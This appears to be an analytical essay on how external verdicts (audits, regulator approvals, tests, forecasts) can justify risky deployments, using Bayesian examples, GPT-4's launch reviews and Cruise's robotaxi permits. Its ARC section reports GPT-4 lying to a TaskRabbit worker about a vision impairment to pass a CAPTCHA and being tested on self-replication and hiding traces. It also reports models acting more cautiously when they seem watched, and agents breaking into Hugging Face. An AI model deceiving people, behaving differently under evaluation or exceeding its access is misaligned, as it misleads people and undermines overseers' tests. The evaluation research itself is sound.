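# Using a favourable external verdict to justify a risky AI deployment decision

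## What an external verdict is and how much it can show

An external verdict is a judgement on an AI system, or on a decision about one, by someone other than the people who want to go ahead. Developers cite such verdicts when they release a new model, and public bodies cite them when they start using a system in public. They usually claim that an outsider examined the system or the decision and was satisfied. That can be a good reason to proceed, but it can be a weak one if the outsider examined an earlier version of the system or had no way to find the fault that mattered.

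Such verdicts come in five main kinds. An approval is a decision by a body with legal power, usually a regulator, that an applicant may do something. A vote is a collective decision by a commission or board, whose members may disagree in public. In a test, a laboratory runs the system on chosen inputs and reports how it performed. An audit is broader. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a definition of an audit as a systematic check of the claims, expectations or standards attached to an AI system, and lists methods ranging from statistics on a model's inputs and outputs to code review and ethnography. In a forecast, experts estimate the probability of some future harm, and a low estimate serves as reassurance.

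In each case, the decision-maker is the developer or public body that decides whether to deploy and then cites the verdict. It often also asks the question, and may choose the assessor, the person or body that answers it. The decision mostly affects other people. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that users, insurers, investors and policymakers receive the benefits and bear the risks of these systems but have little ability to scrutinise them. They add that when an assessment depends on confidential information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether anyone publishes it.

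A verdict's scope is the version of the system, the setting, the period and the kinds of harm it covers. People tend to leave this out when they quote the verdict later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can be accurate when it is issued but misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

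### Who judges the most advanced models

Much of the argument about external verdicts concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art. Before releasing one, a developer typically assembles a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, scores the model's responses, and compares the scores with those of earlier models or with a fixed threshold. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports that every major laboratory now publishes evaluations before it deploys a new model. ("Red-teaming" is the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave.)

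Many of the results appear in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, testing and safeguards. The card may contain an outside assessor's findings, but as a whole it is not an external verdict, because the developer writes it.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It also reviews developers' own risk assessments. Donations pay for most of its work, and it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it heavily uses free model access they provide.

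The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests leading models before and after release and studies ways to make them safer. Its funding is £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. In July 2026 the government moved it into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

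Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. During 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations and says that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By November, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre had funding of $10 million a year, no permanent head and a new, informal line of reporting to the White House, and had stopped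 publishing its research. It still released draft guidance for comment later that month.

METR, AISI and CAISI all describe their own work as research, testing and advice. None of them describes it as licensing.

### Evidence, permission and protection

That matters because a decision-maker can use a favourable verdict in three ways, and public statements often run them together.

One use of a favourable verdict is as evidence that the risk is low. The strength of this evidence depends on what the assessor would have concluded if the system had been dangerous. If the assessor would have reached the same verdict either way, it is no evidence of low risk, however eminent the assessor.

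A verdict can also serve as permission to act, but only if it comes from a body entitled to grant that permission. A regulator's approval stays in force until someone withdraws it or a court strikes it down, even if the regulator was wrong about the risk. Even an excellent laboratory result gives no such authority. Permission matters as well as evidence because a developer may be right that its system is safe and still have no right to decide alone to impose the remaining risk on strangers.

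The last use is protection from blame or liability. After an accident, a decision-maker who consulted a respected assessor can say that it took reasonable care. A legislature can strengthen this defence by creating a presumption of due care, which means that a court treats due care as established unless the other side disproves it. One argument for this protection is that fewer developers would submit to inspection without it. But a decision-maker who mainly wants protection needs only a respectable verdict, and has little reason to pay for a harder test that might come out badly.

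An external verdict can serve as permission or as evidence, and problems start when one is substituted for the other. Answering "is it safe?" with "the regulator approved it" offers permission in place of evidence, unless the regulator examined the danger in question. Diakopoulos makes the related point that audits produce information, which somebody else still has to understand and act on.

### How far a pass should move a belief

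Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much new information, such as an external verdict, should change a probability.

Suppose a decision-maker thinks a system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and 95% of safe systems pass the assessor's test. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 would be safe, and 855 of those would pass. If half of the 100 unsafe systems also pass, 50 of the 905 passes are cases of false assurance, meaning a favourable verdict on an unsafe system. A system that passes therefore still has about a 5.5% chance of being unsafe. If only 5% of unsafe systems pass, that chance falls to 5 in 860, or about 0.6%.

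The same calculation in terms of odds is shorter:

odds of safety after a pass = odds of safety before × (pass rate of safe systems ÷ pass rate of unsafe systems)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a favourable verdict if the system is safe divided by the probability if it is unsafe. The lenient test has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9, so a favourable verdict raises the odds of safety from 9:1 to about 17:1. The strict test has a ratio of 19, so a favourable verdict raises them to 171:1.

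Nearly all of the difference comes from how often unsafe systems pass. If every safe system passed the lenient test, instead of 95% of them, the chance of danger after a pass would fall only from 5.5% to 5.3%. That chance also depends on the starting belief. A sceptic who first put the chance of danger at 50% would still put it at about 34% after a pass on the lenient test, so two people can read the same verdict correctly and still disagree about the release.

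Assessors seldom publish how often unsafe systems pass their assessments. To measure this, they would need a collection of systems already known to be unsafe in the relevant way, and they have none for the gravest risks. They can more easily report how often attacks succeeded against the model they tested, but Kaur uses invented rates to show why that number is a poor substitute. If an attack method works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the method works on 90% of both, a failed attack leaves those odds unchanged.

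A clean result shows even less when the harm is rare. Kaur asks how well a clean result on 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public set of test prompts) distinguishes a model from a safer one that produces harmful output half as often. If the two models produce harmful output on 1% and 0.5% of prompts, the clean result is about 14 times as probable from the safer model, which lowers the chance of having the worse model from the 10% assumed above to 0.8%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean result is only about 1.3 times as probable from the safer model, and the chance falls only to 7.9%.

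The number of prompts required follows from a simple approximation:

n ≈ ln k ÷ [p(1 − r)]

If a safer model would respond harmfully half as often as a worse one, and the worse one does so on 1% of prompts, a test with no harmful responses needs about 138 prompts to double the odds that the tested model is the safer one. If the worse model's rate is 1 in 100,000, the test needs roughly 139,000 prompts.

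Kaur defends such tests against their critics when the harm is common. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts without a failure provide evidence 1.4 times as strong as a single observed failure does. For rare harms, a method of attack that sharply separates safe from unsafe models is more useful than a longer list of prompts.

All of this assumes that the trials are roughly independent and that the test resembles real use. The second assumption can fail if a model recognises that it is being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, in which researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who appeared to be asking. The models' answers tended to be more cautious when the requests appeared to come from employees of AI laboratories. Unsafe systems may therefore pass more often than the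 test design suggests, by an unknown amount, although the effects were small on average and don't prove that tests in general mislead.

An auditor can get round some of these limits by examining records and interviewing staff as well as watching outputs, but how much this adds depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit supports. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and regard the top two as not yet feasible.

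### From a probability to a decision

Even a well-founded low probability does not settle whether to go ahead. Take a developer whose model has just passed a test. It can release now, or it can spend three more months on work that would find and repair any fault. Waiting would cost £4 million in lost benefits. Releasing an unsafe model would do £100 million of harm. (The figures are invented.)

The expected loss from releasing now is the probability of danger times the harm. After the lenient test it is 5.5% of £100 million, or £5.5 million, which is more than the cost of waiting. After the strict test it is about £0.6 million, which is less. The dividing line is the cost of waiting divided by the harm, here 4%. Changing the harm changes the answer:

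| Harm if the model is unsafe | Expected loss after the lenient test | Expected loss after the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| £20 million | £1.1 million | £0.1 million |
| £100 million | £5.5 million | £0.6 million |
| £1 billion | £55 million | £6 million |

The developer should wait even after the strict test if £1 billion is at stake, and release even after the lenient one if the figure is £20 million. The same fault might put only £20 million at stake if the developer can undo the release. A company can switch off a model on its own servers before most of the damage is done, but it cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. The cost of waiting also matters. If the delay cost £8 million because the model would have done a great deal of good in those months, releasing after the lenient test would be the better choice in the £100 million case.

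The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the developer would have to pay only a tenth of the £100 million but would bear the whole cost of delay. After the lenient test, its expected loss is £0.55 million if it releases the model and £4 million if it waits, so release is in its interest, although waiting is cheaper for everyone taken together. If the favourable verdict also shields the developer from liability, it would pay even less of the £100 million, while the chance that the model is unsafe would stay at 5.5%.

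## GPT-4: a safety board, an outside test and a forecast

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, finished training its language model GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Three groups at least partly outside the company had a role in assessing the model or its launch. A safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest backer, was supposed to approve deployments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI also recruited forecasters to predict how the timing and style of the launch would affect the race between AI developers, and their forecast partly went against OpenAI's plan. Only the safety board was meant to have a say in whether a deployment went ahead.

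### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a statement of safety practices for the British government, the companies defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in other products. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

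The board was only partly external. Both companies stood to profit from GPT-4, so neither was a disinterested judge of whether to deploy it. A joint board still lets each company's reviewers object to the other's launch, which is more of a check than a product team reviewing itself. The board gave its approval under rules that the companies had written themselves and that had no legal backing.

An approval's value as evidence of safety depended on the tests behind it, which seem to have been rough at first. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who sat on OpenAI's board of directors until November 2023, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (2026). She compared making AI models to alchemy, because nobody has a settled way to test them for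 safety.

Toner has also alleged, more seriously, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the directors that the safety board had approved a set of GPT-4 features when it had not approved most of them. According to Silicon UK, she said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors had learned on Twitter about ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and she gave this as an example of why they felt they had no effective oversight.

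Another allegation, which Windows Central summarised from earlier reporting, is that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Altman reportedly attended a meeting of the directors without mentioning the test. Windows Central also reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the joint review does not settle the matter, because the companies could have reviewed the model after a limited test.

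Sworn evidence came later and mostly concerns a later model. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, jurors watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

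Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about a launch. She named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer also claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), OpenAI's general answer was that the lawsuit was mainly meant to undermine a competitor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. These replies concern Musk's motives, which have little bearing on whether Murati's recollection is accurate. But the witnesses against Altman also had histories with him. Toner had voted to remove him in 2023, and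 Murati now runs another AI company.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not show what jurors thought of the testimony on the safety board. Toner's and Murati's accounts remain allegations, although Murati gave hers under oath and was describing a conversation she took part in.

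### When someone misreports an approval

If Toner is right, the directors had only an executive's report of a verdict, a problem that better testing could not have solved. The strength of that report as evidence depends on how often the executive would report an approval that the safety board had not given.

In the earlier example, 860 of 1,000 systems passed the strict test, 5 of them unsafe, while 45 safe systems and 95 unsafe ones failed it. Suppose that the safety board approves exactly the systems that pass, and that the directors rely on an executive who reports every real approval but also falsely reports approval for a fifth of the systems that failed. The directors then hear of 888 approvals, of which 860 are real and 28 are false (9 for safe systems and 19 for unsafe ones). Of the 888 systems, 24 are unsafe, so the chance that a system is unsafe is 2.7% after a reported approval,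 compared with 0.6% after a real one.

In general, if *a* is the pass rate of safe systems, *b* the pass rate of unsafe systems and *m* the share of missing approvals that someone reports as given, then:

likelihood ratio of a reported approval = [a + m(1 − a)] ÷ [b + m(1 − b)]

With *m* at a fifth, the ratio falls from 19 to 4. With *m* at a half it falls to about 1.9, so the strict test becomes no more informative than the lenient one. Making the test stricter barely helps. Even if no unsafe system could ever pass, the ratio with *m* at a fifth would be only 4.8, because the false reports would still let unsafe systems through. (These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the equivalent for OpenAI.)

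The calculation gives the same result whether the executive lies, misremembers or confuses approval of one feature with approval of several. It helps to bypass the executive, which the directors could do by requiring the safety board to send them each decision in writing, with the model version, the features covered and any conditions.

That would catch a false claim of approval, but not the reported test in India, for which there was no decision to send. To notice a missing approval, the directors would also need a list of deployments from someone who knows about all of them, which they could compare with the decisions. Murati's allegation is different because, in her account, Altman claimed an exemption from review. A director who asked the safety board about the model might have learned only that the board had no file on it, so somebody would have had to ask the lawyers about the exemption.

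The model may well have been safe. The complaint about permission would still be valid, because under the companies' own rules the decision was the safety board's to make.

### ARC's replication test

Outsiders know ARC's findings mainly from OpenAI's description in the system card attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 for dangers, and gave ARC early access as part of that effort. ARC was to assess "power-seeking", specifically whether the model could replicate autonomously and acquire resources.

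ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on rented cloud servers with a little money and paid access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC also set narrower tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the server it was using.

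In one task that became famous, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

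ARC Evals published a record of the exchange on its website. In their prompt, the testers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, gave it the job of finding someone who could, and pointed it to login details for TaskRabbit. The model therefore did not invent the scheme to get online, although the episode is easy to misread that way. The episode shows that GPT-4 could deceive a person in the course of a task when the testers had arranged most of the steps, but not that it could plan and carry out the whole task of replication.

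On that larger question, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective. OpenAI attached two important limits to the finding:

- ARC had several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one that OpenAI released. The released version had improvements relevant to some of the weaknesses that had held the earlier ones back, including a longer context length (the amount of text the model can handle at once) and better problem-solving in some cases.
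- ARC could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. OpenAI acknowledged that such training could change the result.

In the system card it published on the day it released GPT-4, OpenAI also wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" of the released model's risky capabilities was possible. OpenAI was less precise in the card's introduction, where it reported the conclusion that "the current model" was probably not yet capable of autonomous replication. A reader who stopped there would reasonably have taken this to mean the released model.

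The gap between versions puts a floor under the remaining risk. Suppose ARC's test left a 1% chance that the early version could replicate, and that there was a 3% chance that later changes supplied whatever it lacked. The chance that the released model could replicate would then be about 4%. A perfect test of the early version would lower this only to 3%, so the remaining effort would be better spent on testing the final model. (Again, the figures are only for illustration.)

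The missing fine-tuning weakens the result for a different reason. A model may have most of an ability and still fail at a task because nobody has trained it to string the steps together. Such a model may well pass a test that doesn't include fine-tuning, which lowers the likelihood ratio of a pass. In a later paper from ARC's team, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) judged it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could get near autonomous replication with the versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude they had studied. They also concluded that fine-tuning by the developers could substantially increase the relevant abilities even if it was aimed at something else. Ordinary product improvement after a test could therefore make the test out of date.

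Still, ARC's conclusion was probably correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI gave a successor model suitable tools and tested it on autonomous replication tasks. The model completed some of the steps but succeeded in none of 100 trials. If the trials were independent, a model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 only about 5% of the time. The same calculation can't be done for ARC's work on GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't report the number of trials or the success rate.

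OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the test's limits. In the report's acknowledgements, it thanked its outside testers by name and said that taking part was "not an endorsement" of its deployment plans. Anyone who cited the test as clearance for GPT-4 went beyond what OpenAI wrote in the body of the card.

Beth Barnes, who led the evaluation team, wrote that she and her colleagues did not think current systems were capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly. In an interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, she said she wanted someone to check whether potentially very dangerous models are safe before they are built, and certainly before they are released. The GPT-4 exercise fell short of that, but it gave a young team practice with a leading model and showed that a developer could let outsiders look for a catastrophic ability before a launch and publish their findings.

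### The acceleration forecast

ARC tested what GPT-4 might do, but OpenAI was also worried about how its competitors might respond to the launch. In the system card, it used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a race between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more powerful AI sooner. It wrote that this concern was one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4.

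OpenAI recruited forecasters based on their record in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, publicity and method of commercialisation, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that several things would reduce acceleration, including a further six months' delay and a quieter communications strategy than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, an earlier model.

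OpenAI did not wait the further six months. It replied in the card that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet, particularly when a model has new abilities that are easy to use. It did not say in the card whether it had still adopted a quieter strategy for GPT-4. It described its approach to forecasting acceleration as experimental.

The forecasters answered a question about only one kind of harm, so their forecast was not an instruction to stop that OpenAI ignored. A delay could have reduced that harm and still been a mistake overall, because it would have postponed GPT-4's benefits and given OpenAI less time to learn from real use, one of its stated reasons for deploying. A competitor might also have launched a similar model in the meantime, although good forecasters would have allowed for this in their answers.

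What outsiders lack is the size of the predicted effect. A further delay is worthwhile if:

reduction in expected harm from acceleration > cost of six months' delay

OpenAI published the direction of a delay's predicted effect on the chance of a dangerous race, but not its size. A delay that cut that chance by a tenth of a percentage point would be hard to justify, while one that cut it by ten points might justify almost any commercial loss. OpenAI presumably had figures, since it had asked about concrete indicators, but a reader of the card cannot tell whether the forecasters expected a small effect or a large one.

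OpenAI also did the weighing of the commercial cost of waiting against the harm from a race itself, although it would have borne most of that cost and the harm would have fallen largely on everyone else. Only an unusually public-spirited company would have given the forecasters' answer its full weight.

Nobody can fully check the forecast against events, either. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the world in which it waited until September never happened. Observers can count how many competing models appeared afterwards, but they have to guess how many would have appeared anyway. The forecasters' records in competitions are some reason to trust them, but most competition questions resolve within a fixed time and have a known answer. (How well experts forecast the risks of AI in general is a separate question.)

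Despite these weaknesses, the forecast is unusual because it counted against the release date OpenAI chose, while most external verdicts in a system card support release. OpenAI had commissioned the work from outsiders, its own staff had run the project, and it had no obligation to disclose the result. By publishing it, OpenAI gave its critics an argument they could not have made otherwise.

### OpenAI's approval process since GPT-4

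At the end of 2023, OpenAI replaced some of these informal arrangements with its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing and approving advanced models. Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that an advisory group reviews safety reports and sends them to the executives and the board. The executives decide whether to deploy, and the directors can reverse the decision. Sending the reports to the board addresses the problem Toner described, because the directors no longer have to learn the result from the chief executive.

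OpenAI revised the framework in 2025 and still used it in 2026. CyberScoop reported that the revised framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not cover. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the abuses it tests for under the framework. Outside assessors have also played a part, notably in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

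The framework gives the directors more information about the models that OpenAI reviews, but someone at the company still has to judge whether a new model is close enough to a threshold to need a review, which was the point in dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. If that person wrongly decides that a model doesn't need one, the advisory group won't send the directors a report, and they won't have a decision to reverse.

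## Cruise robotaxis: the California vote of August 2023

California required Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to get permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry paying passengers, before it could charge for rides in driverless cars. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It gave Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, the same permission by the same margin. Eleven weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along the street, while Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

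### What the commission decided

Cruise already had most of this permission. It could sell driverless rides in parts of the city from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and give free ones anywhere in the city at any time, according to a CPUC press release (2023). *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, therefore challenged the city to explain why fares alone would lead to more robotaxis. The likely answer is that few companies will run a huge fleet for free. Cruise's chief executive had told investors in July that the city could handle several thousand of its cars, at least ten times the number then permitted, according to Mission Local (2023).

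According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the commission's staff assessed Cruise's application on two points, whether it was complete and whether the company's Passenger Safety Plan was reasonable. In the plan, Cruise had to describe, among other things, how passengers would identify the right car, contact the company during a ride and get help if threatened. The 2020 rules set no minimum standard of driving. The commission left it to the DMV to assess the car's technical ability to drive safely, and for that reason declined to limit Cruise's area, hours or fleet.

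The commission also relied on an external verdict, the DMV's permit. The DMV in turn relied partly on the manufacturer's certification that it had tested its cars and was satisfied they were safe.

All three commissioners in the majority (Alice Reynolds, Darcie Houck and John Reynolds) gave the same basic reason, that the companies had met the rules. John Reynolds also said in the press release that the data needed to compare driverless cars with human drivers did not yet exist. He had been Cruise's top lawyer. Mission Local reported that the law barred him from such votes for only one year, which had passed.

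Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, wanted to postpone the decision until 1 November so that the companies could explain why their cars kept getting in the way of emergency crews. She did not oppose robotaxis in general. Her complaint, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco* (2023), was that the commission lacked "sufficient information" to evaluate safety. (The fifth commissioner, Karen Douglas, was absent.)

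Shiroma and John Reynolds therefore agreed that important evidence was missing, but disagreed about whether a company that had met the existing rules should have to wait for it.

### The fire department's objections

Three days before the vote, the commission held a public meeting about robotaxis and emergency crews. *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023) summarises the evidence. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said her staff had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with their work, for example by blocking fire stations or coming into contact with hoses. The city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds between June 2022 and June 2023. Cruise itself counted 177 occasions when its staff had to go out and retrieve a car, with an average response time of 14 minutes, and Nicholson pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute.

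None of these counts gives a rate. The city depended on emergency calls and reports from its own workers, so it must have missed many incidents. According to the City and County of San Francisco's slides for the meeting, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the city could not learn the true number of unexpected stops because operators did not disclose it. The commission agreed that the incidents were hazardous, but called the city's reports "anecdotes" and approved the application unchanged.

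The commission also had good reasons to reject the city's estimate that Cruise's injury rate was much higher than that of average human drivers. The city had extrapolated from about 790,000 miles and compared the result with a national average that included rural roads. It relied on four collisions, and in three of them a safety driver was in the Cruise car.

But the commission was less demanding about evidence in Cruise's favour. In the same resolution it wrote that Cruise had "maintained a good safety record", and cited five collisions without injury under the company's driverless permit. An appendix describes another driverless Cruise crash, in June 2022, after which people in both vehicles were treated for minor injuries. The commission had presumably left out driving under Cruise's other permits. If 790,000 miles were too few to show that Cruise was dangerous, five collisions under one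 permit were also too little evidence that it was safe.

### The crash-rate study

Before the vote, Cruise (2023) reported that in their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

The human figures came from two university institutes, the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Their researchers had recorded 5.6 million miles driven by San Francisco ride-hail drivers between 2016 and 2018, and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,414 miles. The institutes were respected but not disinterested. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports that GM and Cruise supported the work, a GM subsidiary owned many of the cars, and Cruise developed the statistical model that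 combined the two sets of data. The white paper came out on 27 September, seven weeks after the vote, and Cruise then raised its estimate from 54% fewer collisions to 65%.

Cruise's cars had 36 collisions in that first million miles, which is only 45% below the benchmark. A 65% reduction implies that Cruise counted about 23 of them. It left out collisions that a human driver would not have reported, because its sensors could detect even the tap of a hand. Some adjustment is fair, but Cruise alone made it and judged who was mainly to blame for each crash.

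Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, argued that the study might have overstated how often humans crash, partly by counting some crashes twice. They also compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco and found that Cruise's cars had more crashes per mile and Waymo's had fewer, but they warned that the samples were too small to support a conclusion.

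If Cruise classified its crashes correctly, its figures were fairly strong evidence that its cars had fewer moderately serious crashes than human drivers. The human drivers had 11.8 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury per million miles. Cruise's revised estimate of 74% fewer implies that its cars had about three. If the cars' true crash rate had matched the human drivers' rate, the chance of three or fewer such crashes in a million miles would have been about 0.3%.

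A million miles of driving provides almost no evidence about a fleet's death rate. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles driven. A fleet as safe as the average driver would complete a million miles without a death about 99% of the time, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still do so about 88% of the time. A million miles without a death therefore favours the safer fleet by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, Cruise would have needed about 240 million miles without a death.

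Counting crashes also says little about what a car does after one, which turned out to matter most.

### From the vote to the end of the service

The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. Within days, another drove into wet concrete. On 17 August, a Cruise car collided with a fire department vehicle that was responding to an emergency, and the robotaxi's passenger was hurt. The DMV then asked Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night while it investigated, and the company agreed.

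On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi ran into her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe for the public and believed that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the commission's rules, this automatically suspended the permission the commission had granted in August. Cruise soon stopped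 driverless operations across the country.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a report published in January 2024, the firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. Staff had planned to show the dragging on video rather than describe it, but internet problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to deceive them.

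This was another external verdict, from a firm that Cruise had chosen and paid. The findings were damaging enough to show that the firm had not simply protected its client. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the most favourable part of the firm's conclusion.

The penalties were small compared with the more than $10 billion Cruise had cost GM. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the commission, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (the federal road safety regulator), and a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits did the company far more harm than the penalties. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

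### Was the vote a mistake?

The crash alone does not show that the vote was a mistake. A no vote might not have kept that car off the road, because Cruise could already run free driverless rides all over the city at any hour. The vote also had not led to a fleet of thousands by then, because the DMV had stepped in within days.

A better criticism is that the commissioners voted on 10 August knowing how little information they had. Three months' delay would have cost the companies some fares and given the commission time to collect figures on unexpected stops. The city had also proposed a middle course, letting Cruise add cars in steps as its performance improved. A regulator can stop such an expansion early if things go wrong, so it needs less evidence to approve each step than to approve an unlimited fleet.

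The majority answered that the commission could not rewrite its rules in the middle of an application. John Reynolds said that changing them would take a lengthy formal process. This argument deserves some weight, because companies can hardly plan if a regulator adds requirements after they have met the published ones. But the commission noted in the resolution that it could modify, suspend or revoke any permission it had granted. Temporarily requiring reports of unexpected stops would have been a modest use of that power.

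Cruise's conduct after the crash is a separate matter, which the commission could not have foreseen from the application. Cruise could abuse its permission without exceeding the terms. The commission had approved an unlimited fleet on the understanding that it and the DMV would monitor the results, and that monitoring depended on Cruise promptly reporting any serious failure.

The vote followed the commission's rules, but it was a poor reason to believe that the cars were safe. I blame mainly the rules, which allowed the commission to approve thousands of cars without knowing how often they got stuck.

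### Waymo under the same permission

Waymo has now driven far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reported 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%. Injury crashes were down 81% overall.

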